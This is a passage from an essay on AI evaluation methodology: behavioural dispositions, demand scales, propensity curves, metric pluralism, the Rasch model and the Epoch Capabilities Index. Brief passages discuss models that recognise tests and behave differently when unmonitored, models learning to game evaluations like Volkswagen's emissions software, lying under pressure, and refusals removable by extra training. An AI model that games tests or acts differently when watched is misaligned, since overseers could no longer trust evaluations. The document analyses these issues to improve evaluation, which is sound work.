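How independent the evidence is therefore depends on how researchers assigned the label and how thoroughly they tested it. In the addition study, the labels came from the numbers in the prompt, which the researchers controlled, not from the model's answers. The causal test could also have failed, as it did with the scrambled helix. Millière and Rathkopf add that some circularity is harmless if researchers are willing to revise both their idea of the capability and their account of the mechanism. For example, researchers may use a human idea of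 deduction to look for a mechanism, then change that idea when the mechanism doesn't fit. Millière and Rathkopf also warn that a feature researchers can decode may contribute little to what the model does, so finding one that matches a familiar concept isn't enough.

Benchmark Profiling could meet this objection with a fairly simple experiment. The researchers would zero the weights for each of the ten abilities in turn, each time testing the model on new questions for all ten, written in a different format. If the labels are right, removing the deduction weights, for example, should lower performance most on the deduction questions.

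## The case for measuring behaviour without explaining it

If researchers need behaviour to label a model's parts, as in Benchmark Profiling, an evaluator might ask why anyone should look inside at all. People often measure effects they can't explain. Doctors knew what dose of aspirin brings down a fever about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how the drug works. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* that evaluation can become a measurement science in this way, without interpretability. They also think most evaluation doesn't yet measure the properties it claims to.

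### Capabilities and propensities as dispositions

A disposition is a stable property defined by what something would do under given conditions. A wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if something hit it hard enough. Voudouris and colleagues argue that an AI system's capabilities and propensities are dispositions too, and write them as a probability:

p(v | π, θ)

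Here v is the behaviour of interest, such as giving the correct answer, and π is the conditions, or features of the situation that might affect the behaviour, such as the number of digits in a sum. The symbol θ stands for whatever properties of the system combine with those conditions to produce the behaviour. The vertical bar means "given", so the whole expression is the probability that a system with properties θ does v under conditions π. To measure a disposition, researchers keep the system fixed, change π and record how the probability changes. They get a curve, or a surface if they vary several conditions, and they never have to observe θ.

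A model's capabilities show in how its behaviour changes with the demands of a task, such as the number of steps in a calculation, while its propensities show in how its behaviour changes with incentives, such as whether the user seems to be watching.

Voudouris and colleagues accept that something in the system must help to cause the behaviour. But they call the measurement of dispositions "logically independent" of mechanistic interpretability, because one can show that a causal relationship exists without explaining it. Someone who strikes identical glasses with increasing force can learn how much force breaks them without knowing the structure of glass. Similarly, an evaluator can find the difficulty at which a model starts to fail without knowing why it fails. Such an experiment wouldn't satisfy Borsboom's account of validity, because it varies the conditions and not the capability itself.

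### A cup of tea at 62.5%

Voudouris and colleagues compare benchmark scores to measurements of a cup of tea's temperature made without any theory of how liquids expand when heated. In their example, someone collects eight indicators, including tubes of unknown liquids with one mark on each, a piece of chocolate and two people's hands. They dip each one in the tea and note whether the liquid passes the mark, the chocolate melts or the person flinches. Five of the eight respond, so they report the tea's temperature as 62.5%.

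Counting how many of eight indicators respond to a cup of tea gives some information about how hot it is, because hotter tea sets off more of them. But nobody has worked out which property of the tea the indicators respond to, or calibrated them against it. A different set of eight could give a different number for the same cup, and once all eight respond, the method can't distinguish hot tea from boiling tea. A score of 62.5% on MATH, a benchmark of 12,500 competition problems, has the same faults. It doesn't show whether the model fails on long problems, unfamiliar ones or ones with large numbers.

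The comparison is slightly unfair to benchmarks. Dipping the same eight indicators in two cups will often show which is hotter, and a company choosing between two models may need only that kind of ranking. The comparison is fair when someone uses a benchmark score to predict how a model will do on problems unlike those in the benchmark.

### Four steps of measurement

Voudouris and colleagues propose four steps:

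1. Define the system. A model on its own and the same model behind a safety filter have different dispositions, just as a glass is easier to break outside a padded box. In studies where people attempt a dangerous task with a model's help, the result also depends on the people.
2. State which conditions might cause the behaviour to change. The first guesses may be wrong, as the early theories of heat behind the first thermometers were.
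3. Find a way to measure those conditions before testing the system. Otherwise "difficult" just means "whatever the system got wrong".
4. Vary the conditions systematically, repeat the tests, and estimate how the probability of the behaviour depends on them.

The first illustration is arithmetic. The behaviour v is a correct final answer to a problem with several steps. The conditions π are the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying, all of which anyone can count in advance. The result is a surface showing how accuracy falls as each of these grows. If a single figure is useful, it could be the largest number of steps at which the model nearly always succeeds.

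Their second illustration is honesty under pressure. The conditions are how well the user justifies the request, how urgent or vulnerable the user seems, and whether the conversation seems to be monitored. But the behaviour they choose is giving practical advice that the rules forbid, which a model can do honestly. MASK's pressure test has a more suitable v, a statement that contradicts the model's neutral answer, but somebody would have to rate how strongly each scenario rewards lying. The second illustration shows how easily the first steps can go wrong, and neither illustration comes with data.

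*AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2026), a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, argues that every capability score is an inference that presupposes some theory of what it means to be capable at a task, and that evaluators should state that theory. In the paper's demonstration, reported performance depended strongly on the evaluator's modelling assumptions. Such a theory could define ability as the hardest level at which a model succeeds half the time, without explaining how the model does the task.

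### Rating questions before testing models

The best working example of this approach is the set of general demand scales that Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025; revised version in *Nature*, 2026). They wrote 18 rubrics, each describing one kind of demand at levels from 0 to 5 or more, with three example questions per level. Eleven rubrics cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes. A nineteenth rating records how hard the answer is to guess.

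GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check its ratings, five members of the team rated a sample of 50 questions for each rubric and discussed their larger disagreements. Agreement between their final ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86 on an index where researchers usually consider 0.7 good.

The levels roughly reflect how few people would answer correctly. A question's level is the lowest number *l* for which a random group of 10^*l* people would almost always include someone who gets it right. (The *Nature* article says "highest", but that would put every question at the top level, because larger groups are more likely to include such a person.) At level 3, for example, roughly one person in a hundred would succeed. Zhou and colleagues used this as a rule of thumb and left proper calibration for later.

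Unlike the usual measures of difficulty, Zhou and colleagues' ratings come from a written description and stay the same whichever models take the test. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) explains that classical test theory defines an item's easiness as the share of a particular group that answers it correctly, so the value changes with the group.

For each demand, Zhou and colleagues plot how often a model succeeds at each level, using only questions on which no other demand is higher. They then fit an S-shaped logistic curve and define the model's ability as the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. For example, Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Repeating the hardest questions hundreds of times would lower its average to below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its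 success rate at each level would not change.

The ratings also explain some confusing scores. A small DeepSeek model got 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on an easier set of olympiad problems and 13.3% on a harder set, although the creators of all three present them as tests of mathematical reasoning. The model's quantitative ability is 4.5, while a typical GSM8K question requires only level 2 and the harder olympiad problems require about 4 or 5.

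Zhou and colleagues also checked whether benchmarks test what they claim to. They required a benchmark to cover a wide range of levels of the abilities it claims to test and to demand little of any others. None of the 20 benchmarks met both conditions. Kim and colleagues reached a broadly similar conclusion by disabling weights, but Zhou and colleagues reached theirs without examining any model's internals, which is a good argument for the behavioural approach.

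For each of 15 models, they then trained a simple classifier to predict from the 19 ratings which questions the model would get right. The classifier's AUROC averaged 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A much larger predictor, a Llama model trained on the text of the questions, did equally well on familiar tasks but scored 0.79 on new tasks and much lower on new benchmarks. The classifier took four seconds to train on an ordinary processor, according to the 2025 version, and the Llama predictor took 300 hours on a graphics card.

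These are good results, though some descriptions overstate them. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports "~88% accuracy" on new tasks. The figure seems to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.882, which is a different measure from accuracy and comes from familiar tasks. On new tasks it was 0.852. On new benchmarks, AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to gaps in their collection, which has few very hard questions and lacks many combinations of demands.

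Zhou and colleagues call their scales ratio scales and say that doubling a question's demand halves the log odds of success, but this doesn't fit the logistic curves they use. In those curves, the log odds are proportional to ability minus demand. For a model with an ability of 4.3, moving from level 2 to level 4 reduces this difference from 2.3 to 0.3, which is far more than half. The curves support comparing differences between levels, but they don't show that level 4 is twice as demanding as level 2.

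### From capabilities to propensities

Other researchers have already used the scales. *Scales++* (2025), for example, uses the ratings to select smaller sets of questions so that testing costs less.

A more ambitious extension is to propensities, which need a different curve. More mathematical ability never hurts on a mathematics test, but a model can fail by being too cautious or too reckless. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, therefore give each question a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*, and expect a model to succeed if its propensity lies between them. In simplified form,

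p(success) = A × σ(a(θ − *l*)) × σ(a(*u* − θ))

Here θ is a single number, the strength of the propensity. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) rises from 0 to 1, a sets how sharply success changes near the limits, and A makes the highest probability equal to 1. If there is no upper limit, the last factor is 1 and the formula becomes the usual curve for a capability.

The strongest bias a model can have and still answer correctly depends on the question. For example, a model that prefers red to blue may have to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red makes the model fail. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. The second question therefore has a higher upper limit, and anyone can see this before testing a model.

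Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used prompts to vary four propensities in six model families, including risk aversion and the tendency to answer without the necessary knowledge. They report that propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and that propensities and capabilities together predicted it better than either did alone. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this gain more narrowly, reporting it for the tendency to answer without knowledge, on benchmarks such as TimeQA, where half the questions have no answer in the passage provided.

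Their battery extends the method to 28 propensities, from conscientiousness to need for power, but they have not yet used it to estimate any system's propensities. GPT-4o wrote 8,376 questions, each with an intended range of propensity levels, and GPT-5.1 judged each range without seeing the intended one. The two ranges were identical for 30.5% of the questions and within one level at both ends for 83.2%. This shows that one language model can roughly recover the range another wrote a question for. Every question penalises either too little or too much of a propensity, so the battery doesn't include the case that motivated the new curve, in which the same question penalises both.

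### Differences between models and structure within them

A deeper argument for keeping evaluation and interpretability separate is that patterns found across many models need not match those found within a single model. Evaluators often look for structure by comparing many models, as Cronbach's correlational psychologists compared people, whereas interpretability researchers usually study one model at a time.

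Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden argued in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003) that a single factor may account well for differences in test scores between people without operating within any one of them. Different people could even produce their answers by different processes. Peter Molenaar gave a mathematical version of this argument in *A Manifesto on Psychology as Idiographic Science* (2004). Variation between people has the same structure as variation within one person over time only if everyone follows the same process and the statistical properties of that process stay constant. He argued that psychological processes rarely meet these conditions, since people learn and develop.

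In this invented example, five models each take an exam in mathematics and law and may write at most 10,000 words of working. The researcher divides this allowance between the two subjects. Each cell gives the mathematics score first and the law score second.

| Model | Most words for law | Even split | Most words for mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 40 | 30, 30 | 40, 20 |
| B | 30, 50 | 40, 40 | 50, 30 |
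| C | 40, 60 | 50, 50 | 60, 40 |
| D | 50, 70 | 60, 60 | 70, 50 |
| E | 60, 80 | 70, 70 | 80, 60 |

Models that are better at mathematics are also better at law in every column, with a correlation of +1. Within each row the correlation is −1, because each gain in mathematics comes with an equal loss in law. An evaluator who compared the five models under an even split would correctly find a single factor, and might call it general ability, while a colleague who studied only model C would correctly find two tasks competing for a limited resource. But a developer who mistook the factor for a mechanism inside C might give it more words for mathematics and wrongly expect its law score to rise too.

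The factor an evaluator finds across models and the competition an interpretability researcher finds inside C are therefore poor guides to each other. Each field can be correct on its own terms without waiting for the other. Structure found between models can also be unstable. Zhou and colleagues point out that the factors found in language models' scores changed within months as researchers added new models.

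This argument shows only that the two kinds of structure can differ. They may sometimes coincide, and researchers can check whether they do. The argument also groups some behavioural methods with interpretability. In the example, the trade-off showed up in behaviour when the researcher varied the conditions for each model. Voudouris and colleagues' method also varies the conditions for each model, so in this respect it is closer to interpretability than to factor analysis.

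Zhou and colleagues avoid most of the problem by estimating each model's abilities from that model's results alone. Their difficulty levels still depend on comparing people, because level 4 means that few people would succeed, and a question that few people can answer may be easy for a particular model. Their predictions suggest that the share of people who can answer a question is a useful but approximate guide to how difficult it is for language models.

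### Extending the curve to untested conditions

Voudouris and colleagues also want to use behavioural measurement to predict how models would perform in conditions that nobody can safely test. An evaluator can't ask a model to design a working virus to see whether it would succeed. They propose varying the conditions on harmless tasks that share structure with the dangerous ones, then extrapolating the trend to the dangerous tasks. They compare this with estimating a material's strength without breaking it, and concede that the main scientific challenge is finding conditions that both kinds of task share.

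Extending a curve beyond the measured range requires an assumption that the data can't supply. Suppose a model gives forbidden advice 1%, 2% and 4% of the time at pressure levels 1, 2 and 3, and nobody may test beyond level 3. A logistic curve through these points predicts about 59% at level 8. A curve that levels off at 5% could pass through the same three points. Choosing between them requires an assumption about how the model works, for instance that whatever restrains it at low pressure keeps weakening as pressure rises.

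Zhou and colleagues' curves include an assumption of this kind. Their rubrics stop at "5 or more", but some models have estimated abilities above 5. To fit the curves, Zhou and colleagues assumed that every model scores zero at level 20 and gave this artificial point half the total weight. This is a reasonable guess, but no model has answered a level 20 question. The tests on new benchmarks don't check it either, because their questions lie within the range of levels already rated.

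Behaviour can also change abruptly. For example, accuracy on smaller numbers did not indicate the change that Kantamneni and Tegmark found at 100 in GPT-J's representation of numbers. A model that recognises tests poses a more serious problem, because its behaviour could vary smoothly across every condition an evaluator can arrange and still be weak evidence of how it behaves when unmonitored.

The comparison with materials supports this objection. Engineers can estimate the tensile strength of steel with a hardness test that only dents it. But the tables that convert hardness to strength come from pulling specimens until they broke. For a dangerous AI capability, there may be no equivalent direct measurements to calibrate a test against.

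Voudouris and colleagues could reply that the necessary assumption is far weaker than a full explanation, and that behavioural evidence can test part of it. An evaluator could fit the curve at levels 1 to 3, predict the result at level 4, and check the prediction if testing there is safe. If it held, a prediction for level 5 would be more credible. This is a good way to extend measurement gradually, but only as far as testing is safe. Their claim of independence is therefore convincing within the tested range but much weaker beyond it.

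Evidence from inside the model could help at that edge even without a complete explanation. Researchers could record a model's activations on a dangerous request without letting it write an answer, and check whether the model uses the same components as on the harmless tasks. If it doesn't, they have a reason to distrust the extended curve. If it does, the curve is more credible but could still be wrong, because even a good explanation of a mechanism can leave out something important. Vane's explanation of how aspirin works did not predict its link to Reye's syndrome, a dangerous illness that studies in the early 1980s associated with aspirin use in children with viral infections.

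## The case for keeping several sciences

Voudouris and colleagues would allow evaluation to proceed without interpretability, but they still want evaluation to be a single science of measurement. The opposing view is that even the behavioural methods should stay separate, because they are used to answer different questions for different people. The three arguments for this view concern the purposes of evaluation, the meanings of its terms and the dangers of uniformity, and each can be accepted or rejected independently of the others.

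### Averages, worst cases and causes

The three purposes Burden and colleagues identify (comparison, assurance and understanding) can lead to different verdicts on the same results. In this invented example, two AI assistants answer nurses' questions about drug doses, and the table shows how often each is wrong.

| | Short question, adult patient | Short question, child | Long question, adult patient | Long question, child |
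|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 1% | 1% | 3% | 15% |
| Assistant B | 3% | 3% | 11% | 11% |

A hospital that gets equal numbers of all four kinds of question would compare averages and choose A, which is wrong 5% of the time against B's 7%. A regulator who has to protect every kind of patient would compare each assistant's highest error rate on any kind of question and prefer B, at 11% against A's 15%. A researcher looking for causes might ask how much the length of the question matters. Long questions raise both assistants' average error rates by 8 points, so they tie on this measure. She would also notice that length raises A's error rate mainly when the patient is a child, but raises B's equally for all patients, which suggests that the two have different faults.

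No single score per assistant can produce all three rankings. The whole table can, but the three people would have to agree on how to fill it in, and each needs different data. The hospital needs a sample of the questions its own staff ask. In a children's hospital where 70% of questions are long ones about children and the rest are evenly divided, A would be wrong 11% of the time and B only 9.4%. The regulator needs a deliberate search for failures. If one question in 10,000 draws a fatal answer, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a one in ten chance of including such a question. The researcher needs pairs of questions that differ only in length, which neither a typical sample nor a search for failures is likely to supply.

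Burden and colleagues think evaluators can and should combine methods, though the right methods depend on how a system will be used. A company that builds self-driving cars needs guarantees, whereas one that sorts photographs of pets can rely on a benchmark of typical photographs. In early 2025, developers of leading models already used benchmarks alongside safety tests, but other combinations were rare.

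### Effects on users and institutions

Sometimes the purposes differ so much that the evaluators aren't measuring the same thing. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a study of the divide between AI ethics and AI safety, quotes Ibrahim and colleagues' objection that tests of a model "cannot measure its impact on human perception and behavior". Suppose a nurse working alone is right 90% of the time and an AI assistant is right 95% of the time. If she always follows its advice, she will be right 95% of the time. If she checks its advice well, she may do better than either would alone, but if she trusts it only when it agrees with her, she will do no better than before. After a year of relying on it, she may be worse at working alone. The assistant is the same in all these cases, so evaluators can't tell from its answers or activations which of them will happen.

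To learn what effects an assistant has, researchers have to run trials that treat it as an intervention, much as doctors test a drug. Such trials are slow and expensive, and a new model may replace the one under test before the results are in. Effects on institutions, such as a hospital hiring fewer pharmacists, take longer still. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) cites a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that tests before release had become increasingly sophisticated, while monitoring after release still lacked validated methods and even a common terminology. Field studies therefore need to stay a distinct method, but they would gain from some standardisation of their own.

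### Incommensurability and the word "capability"

The communities would have a deeper reason to stay separate if they could not fully translate one another's claims. Sankey (2006), in *Incommensurability*, defines incommensurable theories as incomparable, or comparable only to a limited extent. Paul Feyerabend and Thomas Kuhn each proposed in 1962 that science contains such theories. The standard example is mass, which is conserved in Newton's physics but can turn into energy in Einstein's. Shapere (1998), in an encyclopedia entry with the same title, attributes to both men the view that the two concepts of mass are too different to compare at all.

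Kuhn later narrowed his position to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* calls taxonomic incommensurability. It affects small groups of terms that scientists define through one another, and it arises when two theories sort the same objects into classes that overlap without either containing the other. Ancient astronomers counted the Sun and the Moon as planets but not the Earth, while Copernicus counted the Earth but not the Sun or the Moon. Mars is a planet in both systems, so the two classes overlap. Nobody can use "planet" in both senses within one astronomy, although a historian can learn both.

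Regulators and businesses mean different things by "capability evaluation", but their uses don't meet this condition. If a model finds a security hole in a company's network, the regulator sees a danger and the company sees a saving, but they agree about what the model did. Calling one a danger test and the other an automation test would avoid the confusion. Burden and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act uses "evaluation" both for measuring capabilities and for identifying risks, and better drafting could fix that too.

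A model that could write malware but refuses to is a harder case. A benchmark evaluator scores it zero, but a safety evaluator may credit it with the capability because a little extra training would remove the refusals. The two classify the model differently, but each can state the other's claim in plain words ("writes no malware as released", "writes malware after this training") and test it.

"Lying" is the closest parallel to Kuhn's example of "planet", a word that had different meanings in rival astronomical theories. A model under pressure may contradict its neutral answer without internally representing its statement as false, or represent the statement as false without contradicting its neutral answer, so the pressure test and the probe identify overlapping but different sets of statements. But evaluators and interpretability researchers have no rival theories of language models that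 would give "lying" different meanings. They have two tests that share a name, and assuming that both therefore measure the same thing is the jingle fallacy.

The literature also shows little sign that the communities can't understand one another. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* found that 75% of papers on AI ethics and 76% of those on AI safety included the theme that safety claims should carry authority only when evidence supports them. Both groups complain that benchmarks and probes may not measure what they are meant to measure. The theme about evidence was most common in papers that leave the two fields to coexist separately, which suggests that the communities neglect each other's work more than they misunderstand it.

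Kuhn also thought that scientists who understand each other perfectly may still weigh their values differently, and that there is no formula for weighing them. The values he listed were accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, to which *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) adds a margin of safety under worst-case uncertainty. Evaluators also weigh these values differently. The hospital in the example might give up some safety margin for better average performance, but the regulator would not.

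Some goals even exclude one another mathematically. Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2017 that several reasonable standards of fairness can't all hold at once. Imagine a tool that predicts which defendants will reoffend. Let *p* be the share of a group who do reoffend, PPV the share of flagged people who do, and FNR the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses. The share of harmless people whom it wrongly flags is then

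*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose half of one group and a fifth of another reoffend. If PPV is 80% and FNR is 20% in both groups, the tool must wrongly flag 20% of the people who don't reoffend in the first group but only 5% in the second. People who disagree about whether this is fair can understand every term in the formula. They disagree about what the tool should aim for, which supports the argument from purpose rather than the one from incommensurability.

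### Benchmarking as a monoculture

The third argument is that merging the methods, even if possible, would do harm. Its main evidence is the history of AI research in Koch and Peterson's *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024). In 1985, when funders were losing patience with AI, Allen Sears of DARPA, the US military's research agency, proposed that researchers compete for grants. In speech recognition, the grant would go to the program that transcribed the most words correctly from recordings that were new to it. At the first contest, in 1987, a statistical program narrowly beat one built on linguistic rules. The next year, when five more teams competed, it won decisively. Counting correct words was a crude test, but it did more than years of debate to settle the dispute with linguists, who had dismissed statistical methods as "dumb engineering".

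Accuracy then gradually displaced other values. Papers had often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which favored programs that learned from little data, but tables of accuracy alone largely replaced these plots. After a neural network won the 2012 ImageNet contest by a wide margin, publications on deep learning multiplied, while those on other methods stayed level even as the field grew quickly. Koch and Peterson call the result an "epistemic monoculture", after farms that grow a single crop. Progress was very fast, but it displaced models that people could explain or train cheaply. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later account of the same history, adds that deep learning's opacity made it harder to judge work by anything other than benchmarks.

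Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, think that settling on one measure too early is a greater danger for safety research, because people have to work out together what counts as safe or aligned, whereas whether a photograph contains a bird doesn't depend on the evaluator. Researchers who settle too early may improve the wrong thing and abandon ideas they will need later. Long short-term memory, a neural network design published in 1997, attracted little attention for years while the field preferred other methods, but it later powered voice assistants. Lotfi and colleagues therefore suggest that conferences score papers under several systems, one rewarding novelty and another rewarding benchmark results, and accept the best from each. They concede that nobody can observe the discoveries that benchmarking prevented, but they compare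 protecting varied research to conserving species, which people do without knowing which ones will matter.

This history is weaker evidence against common standards than it first appears. Koch and Peterson describe the variety that preceded benchmarking as "unproductive tribalism", and they consider it impossible to answer whether a monoculture builds knowledge better or worse. Benchmarks coexisted with several competing families of models for about 25 years. The field narrowed when large datasets and graphics chips gave one family an advantage, so benchmarking alone was not enough to cause the narrowing. A common test can also help unpopular ideas, as it did in speech recognition. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson says that deep learning carried a stigma until it produced striking results on a benchmark that everyone understood. Finally,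 the monoculture was in methods for building AI, and the standard that contributed to it was a single score.

### The measurement trap

Gasser and colleagues object to relying on measurement as an outside check at all. The tests meant to check AI developers come from the same industry, under the same competitive pressures, so developers learn what the tests reward. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran during the test. AI developers could deliberately do something similar, but Gasser and colleagues warn that a model can also learn to do well on tests without anyone intending it.

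They consider a single overall score especially harmful, because it can rise while safety or fairness gets worse. They recommend "metrics pluralism", the use of several measures that constrain one another. For a hiring system, these might be accuracy, whether it selects equally from different groups, and whether its results hold up on new kinds of applicant. They also want evaluators with different incentives, and tests that expire unless someone revalidates them.

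Parts of the argument go too far. Gasser and colleagues write that models adapt while an evaluation is under way, but in an ordinary evaluation the model's weights don't change. Developers usually adapt the model afterwards, by choosing training data or deciding which version to keep. Benchmarking's long record of success also counts against the claim that every test under pressure must decay. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* recounts that benchmarks worked even though machine learning researchers put test data on the internet, against statisticians' advice to lock it away.

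Several measures help only if they fail for different reasons. If three tests each miss a fault 20% of the time, independently, all three will miss it 0.8% of the time. If they tend to miss it in the same cases, the figure could be as high as 20%. A benchmark, a red team and a probe use very different methods, but a developer who pays for all three and chooses which results to publish removes much of their independence. The need for independence therefore supports having separate evaluators more than separate sciences.

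### Common rules for different methods

Unifiers can accept several methods and still ask for shared rules of evidence. In *Rigor in AI*, for example, Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) want researchers to state and justify their background assumptions, values, constructs, methods, findings and conclusions, but don't prescribe which ones to choose. The hospital's sample, the regulator's search and the researcher's paired questions could all meet these demands. The funders who mandated depression scales, by contrast, prescribed the instrument itself. Chouldechova and colleagues' analysis of attack success rates, which began with a medical trial, applies one rule to two very different methods.

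Pluralists also need rules for what to do when instruments disagree. Gasser and colleagues recall that the Hubble telescope went into orbit with a misshapen mirror because the device that checked its shape was faulty. An investigation later found that two instruments of a more conventional design had revealed the flaw before launch, but the contractor trusted the newer device and dismissed their results. More instruments would not have helped without such a rule.

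This reply answers the argument from incommensurability, since evaluators can translate their terms well enough to follow common rules, but it doesn't answer the argument from purpose. Evaluators can use rules of evidence to establish that the hospital, the regulator and the researcher have each answered their own question properly, but not to turn one answer into another or decide whose question matters most. These limits are a good reason to keep several methods and several quantities, but not several standards of proof.

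The argument from uniformity is still useful as a warning about how people write the rules. If the rules required researchers to validate every measure on many independent models, they would exclude interpretability studies that examine a single model in detail. They would also exclude evaluators without access to a model's weights if they required an explanation of the mechanism behind every score. Lotfi and colleagues add that regulators are already writing assumptions from benchmarking into law, where they will be much harder to revise.

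## Whether capabilities are stable quantities

Shared rules of evidence lead to a shared science of measurement only if there is something stable to measure. A capability would be a good candidate if a system's score for it stayed the same when evaluators changed the questions or the other systems they tested. Item response theory, the branch of psychometrics that includes the Rasch model, is the main attempt to construct such scores.

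### What the Rasch model guarantees

Written in terms of the probability p of a correct answer, the Rasch model is

p = exp(θ − b) / (1 + exp(θ − b))

where θ is the system's ability and b is the item's difficulty. In this invented example, systems A, B and C have abilities of 0, 1 and 2, and the items have difficulties of 0, 1 and 2.

| | Item 1 (b = 0) | Item 2 (b = 1) | Item 3 (b = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
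| A (θ = 0) | 50% | 27% | 12% |
| B (θ = 1) | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| C (θ = 2) | 88% | 73% | 50% |

In practice, researchers see only right and wrong answers, and work backwards to the abilities and difficulties that would best explain them.

Critics object that ability scores depend on which other systems took the test. If the Rasch model fits, the comparison between A and B does not. Consider only the cases in which exactly one of them is right. On item 1, B is right and A wrong with probability 0.73 × 0.50, or about 0.37. The reverse has probability 0.50 × 0.27, or about 0.13. B is therefore the one that succeeds in 73% of these cases. The figure is also 73% for items 2 and 3, because the difficulty cancels out and leaves

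exp(θ_B) / (exp(θ_A) + exp(θ_B))

An evaluator could estimate the gap between A and B from such cases without knowing how hard the items are or whether C exists. Likewise, the evaluator could compare two items without knowing how able the systems are. Georg Rasch, the Danish statistician who devised the model, called this property specific objectivity.

The guarantee covers only differences. Adding 5 to every ability and difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the choice of zero is arbitrary. The guarantee no longer holds if the items draw on different abilities. If A were better than B at items like item 3 and worse at the others, which one scored higher would depend on how many items of each kind the test contained.

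### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, applies item response theory to whole benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is about a fifth of the possible combinations, and assumed that

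score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α describes how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A program adjusts all these numbers together until the predicted scores are close to the real ones. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can be compared through other models whose scores link their benchmarks. This is useful because models soon reach the top of most benchmarks, which then can't distinguish between them.

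Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the current version estimates a range of plausible values for each number and sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These anchors are a harmless convention, like the freezing and boiling points of water on the Celsius scale.

The slopes matter more. Epoch lets them vary between benchmarks; if they were all equal, the formula would be the Rasch model applied to average scores. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Which benchmark looks harder therefore depends on the model taking them. If the formula is correct, a model's true capability still doesn't depend on the rest of the sample, but estimating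 it requires first estimating the slopes, which takes data from other models.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number fully describes what a model can do. They use one because it is simple and predicts fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions account for 81% of the variation on average. But the errors follow a pattern. Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and several do worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models do the reverse.

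The index also depends on how people divide questions into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty roughly doubles its weight, although the questions and answers are the same. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get a low ECI despite being very capable in their field.

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, repeated tests of three hypotheses with two other measures of general capability, which provides a practical check on how much the choice of index matters. For two of the hypotheses, the results went in the same direction with both measures. The third held with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between pairs of answers, but not with an index from the company Artificial Analysis.

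Adding people to the sample shows more clearly how the scale depends on who takes the tests. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, includes nine groups of human test-takers. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles like ARC-AGI and near chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. On a single scale, the puzzles can't be both easier and harder than the science questions. The lab therefore fitted four abilities, which it named fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (carrying out long tasks) and legacy question answering. The four-ability model predicted scores left out of the fitting much better than a single-ability model did.

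The four abilities are not well established either. Only 6% of test-taker and benchmark pairs have a score, and repeated runs of the program at first produced two different sets of abilities. They produced the same set only after the lab assumed that experts are at least as good as average people at everything and that new releases of a model tend to improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed some human groups and older models differently from the other six. The best models are below the average person in fluid intelligence in those four runs, but probably above in the other six. The two solutions describe the scores equally well.

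### How many capabilities there are

Benchmarks on different subjects rank models similarly. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between those in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between those in different categories. Researchers use two related techniques to look for a common source of such correlations. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation among models, then a second sum that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. Factor analysis is similar but sets aside variation specific to one test, such as an effect of its answer format.

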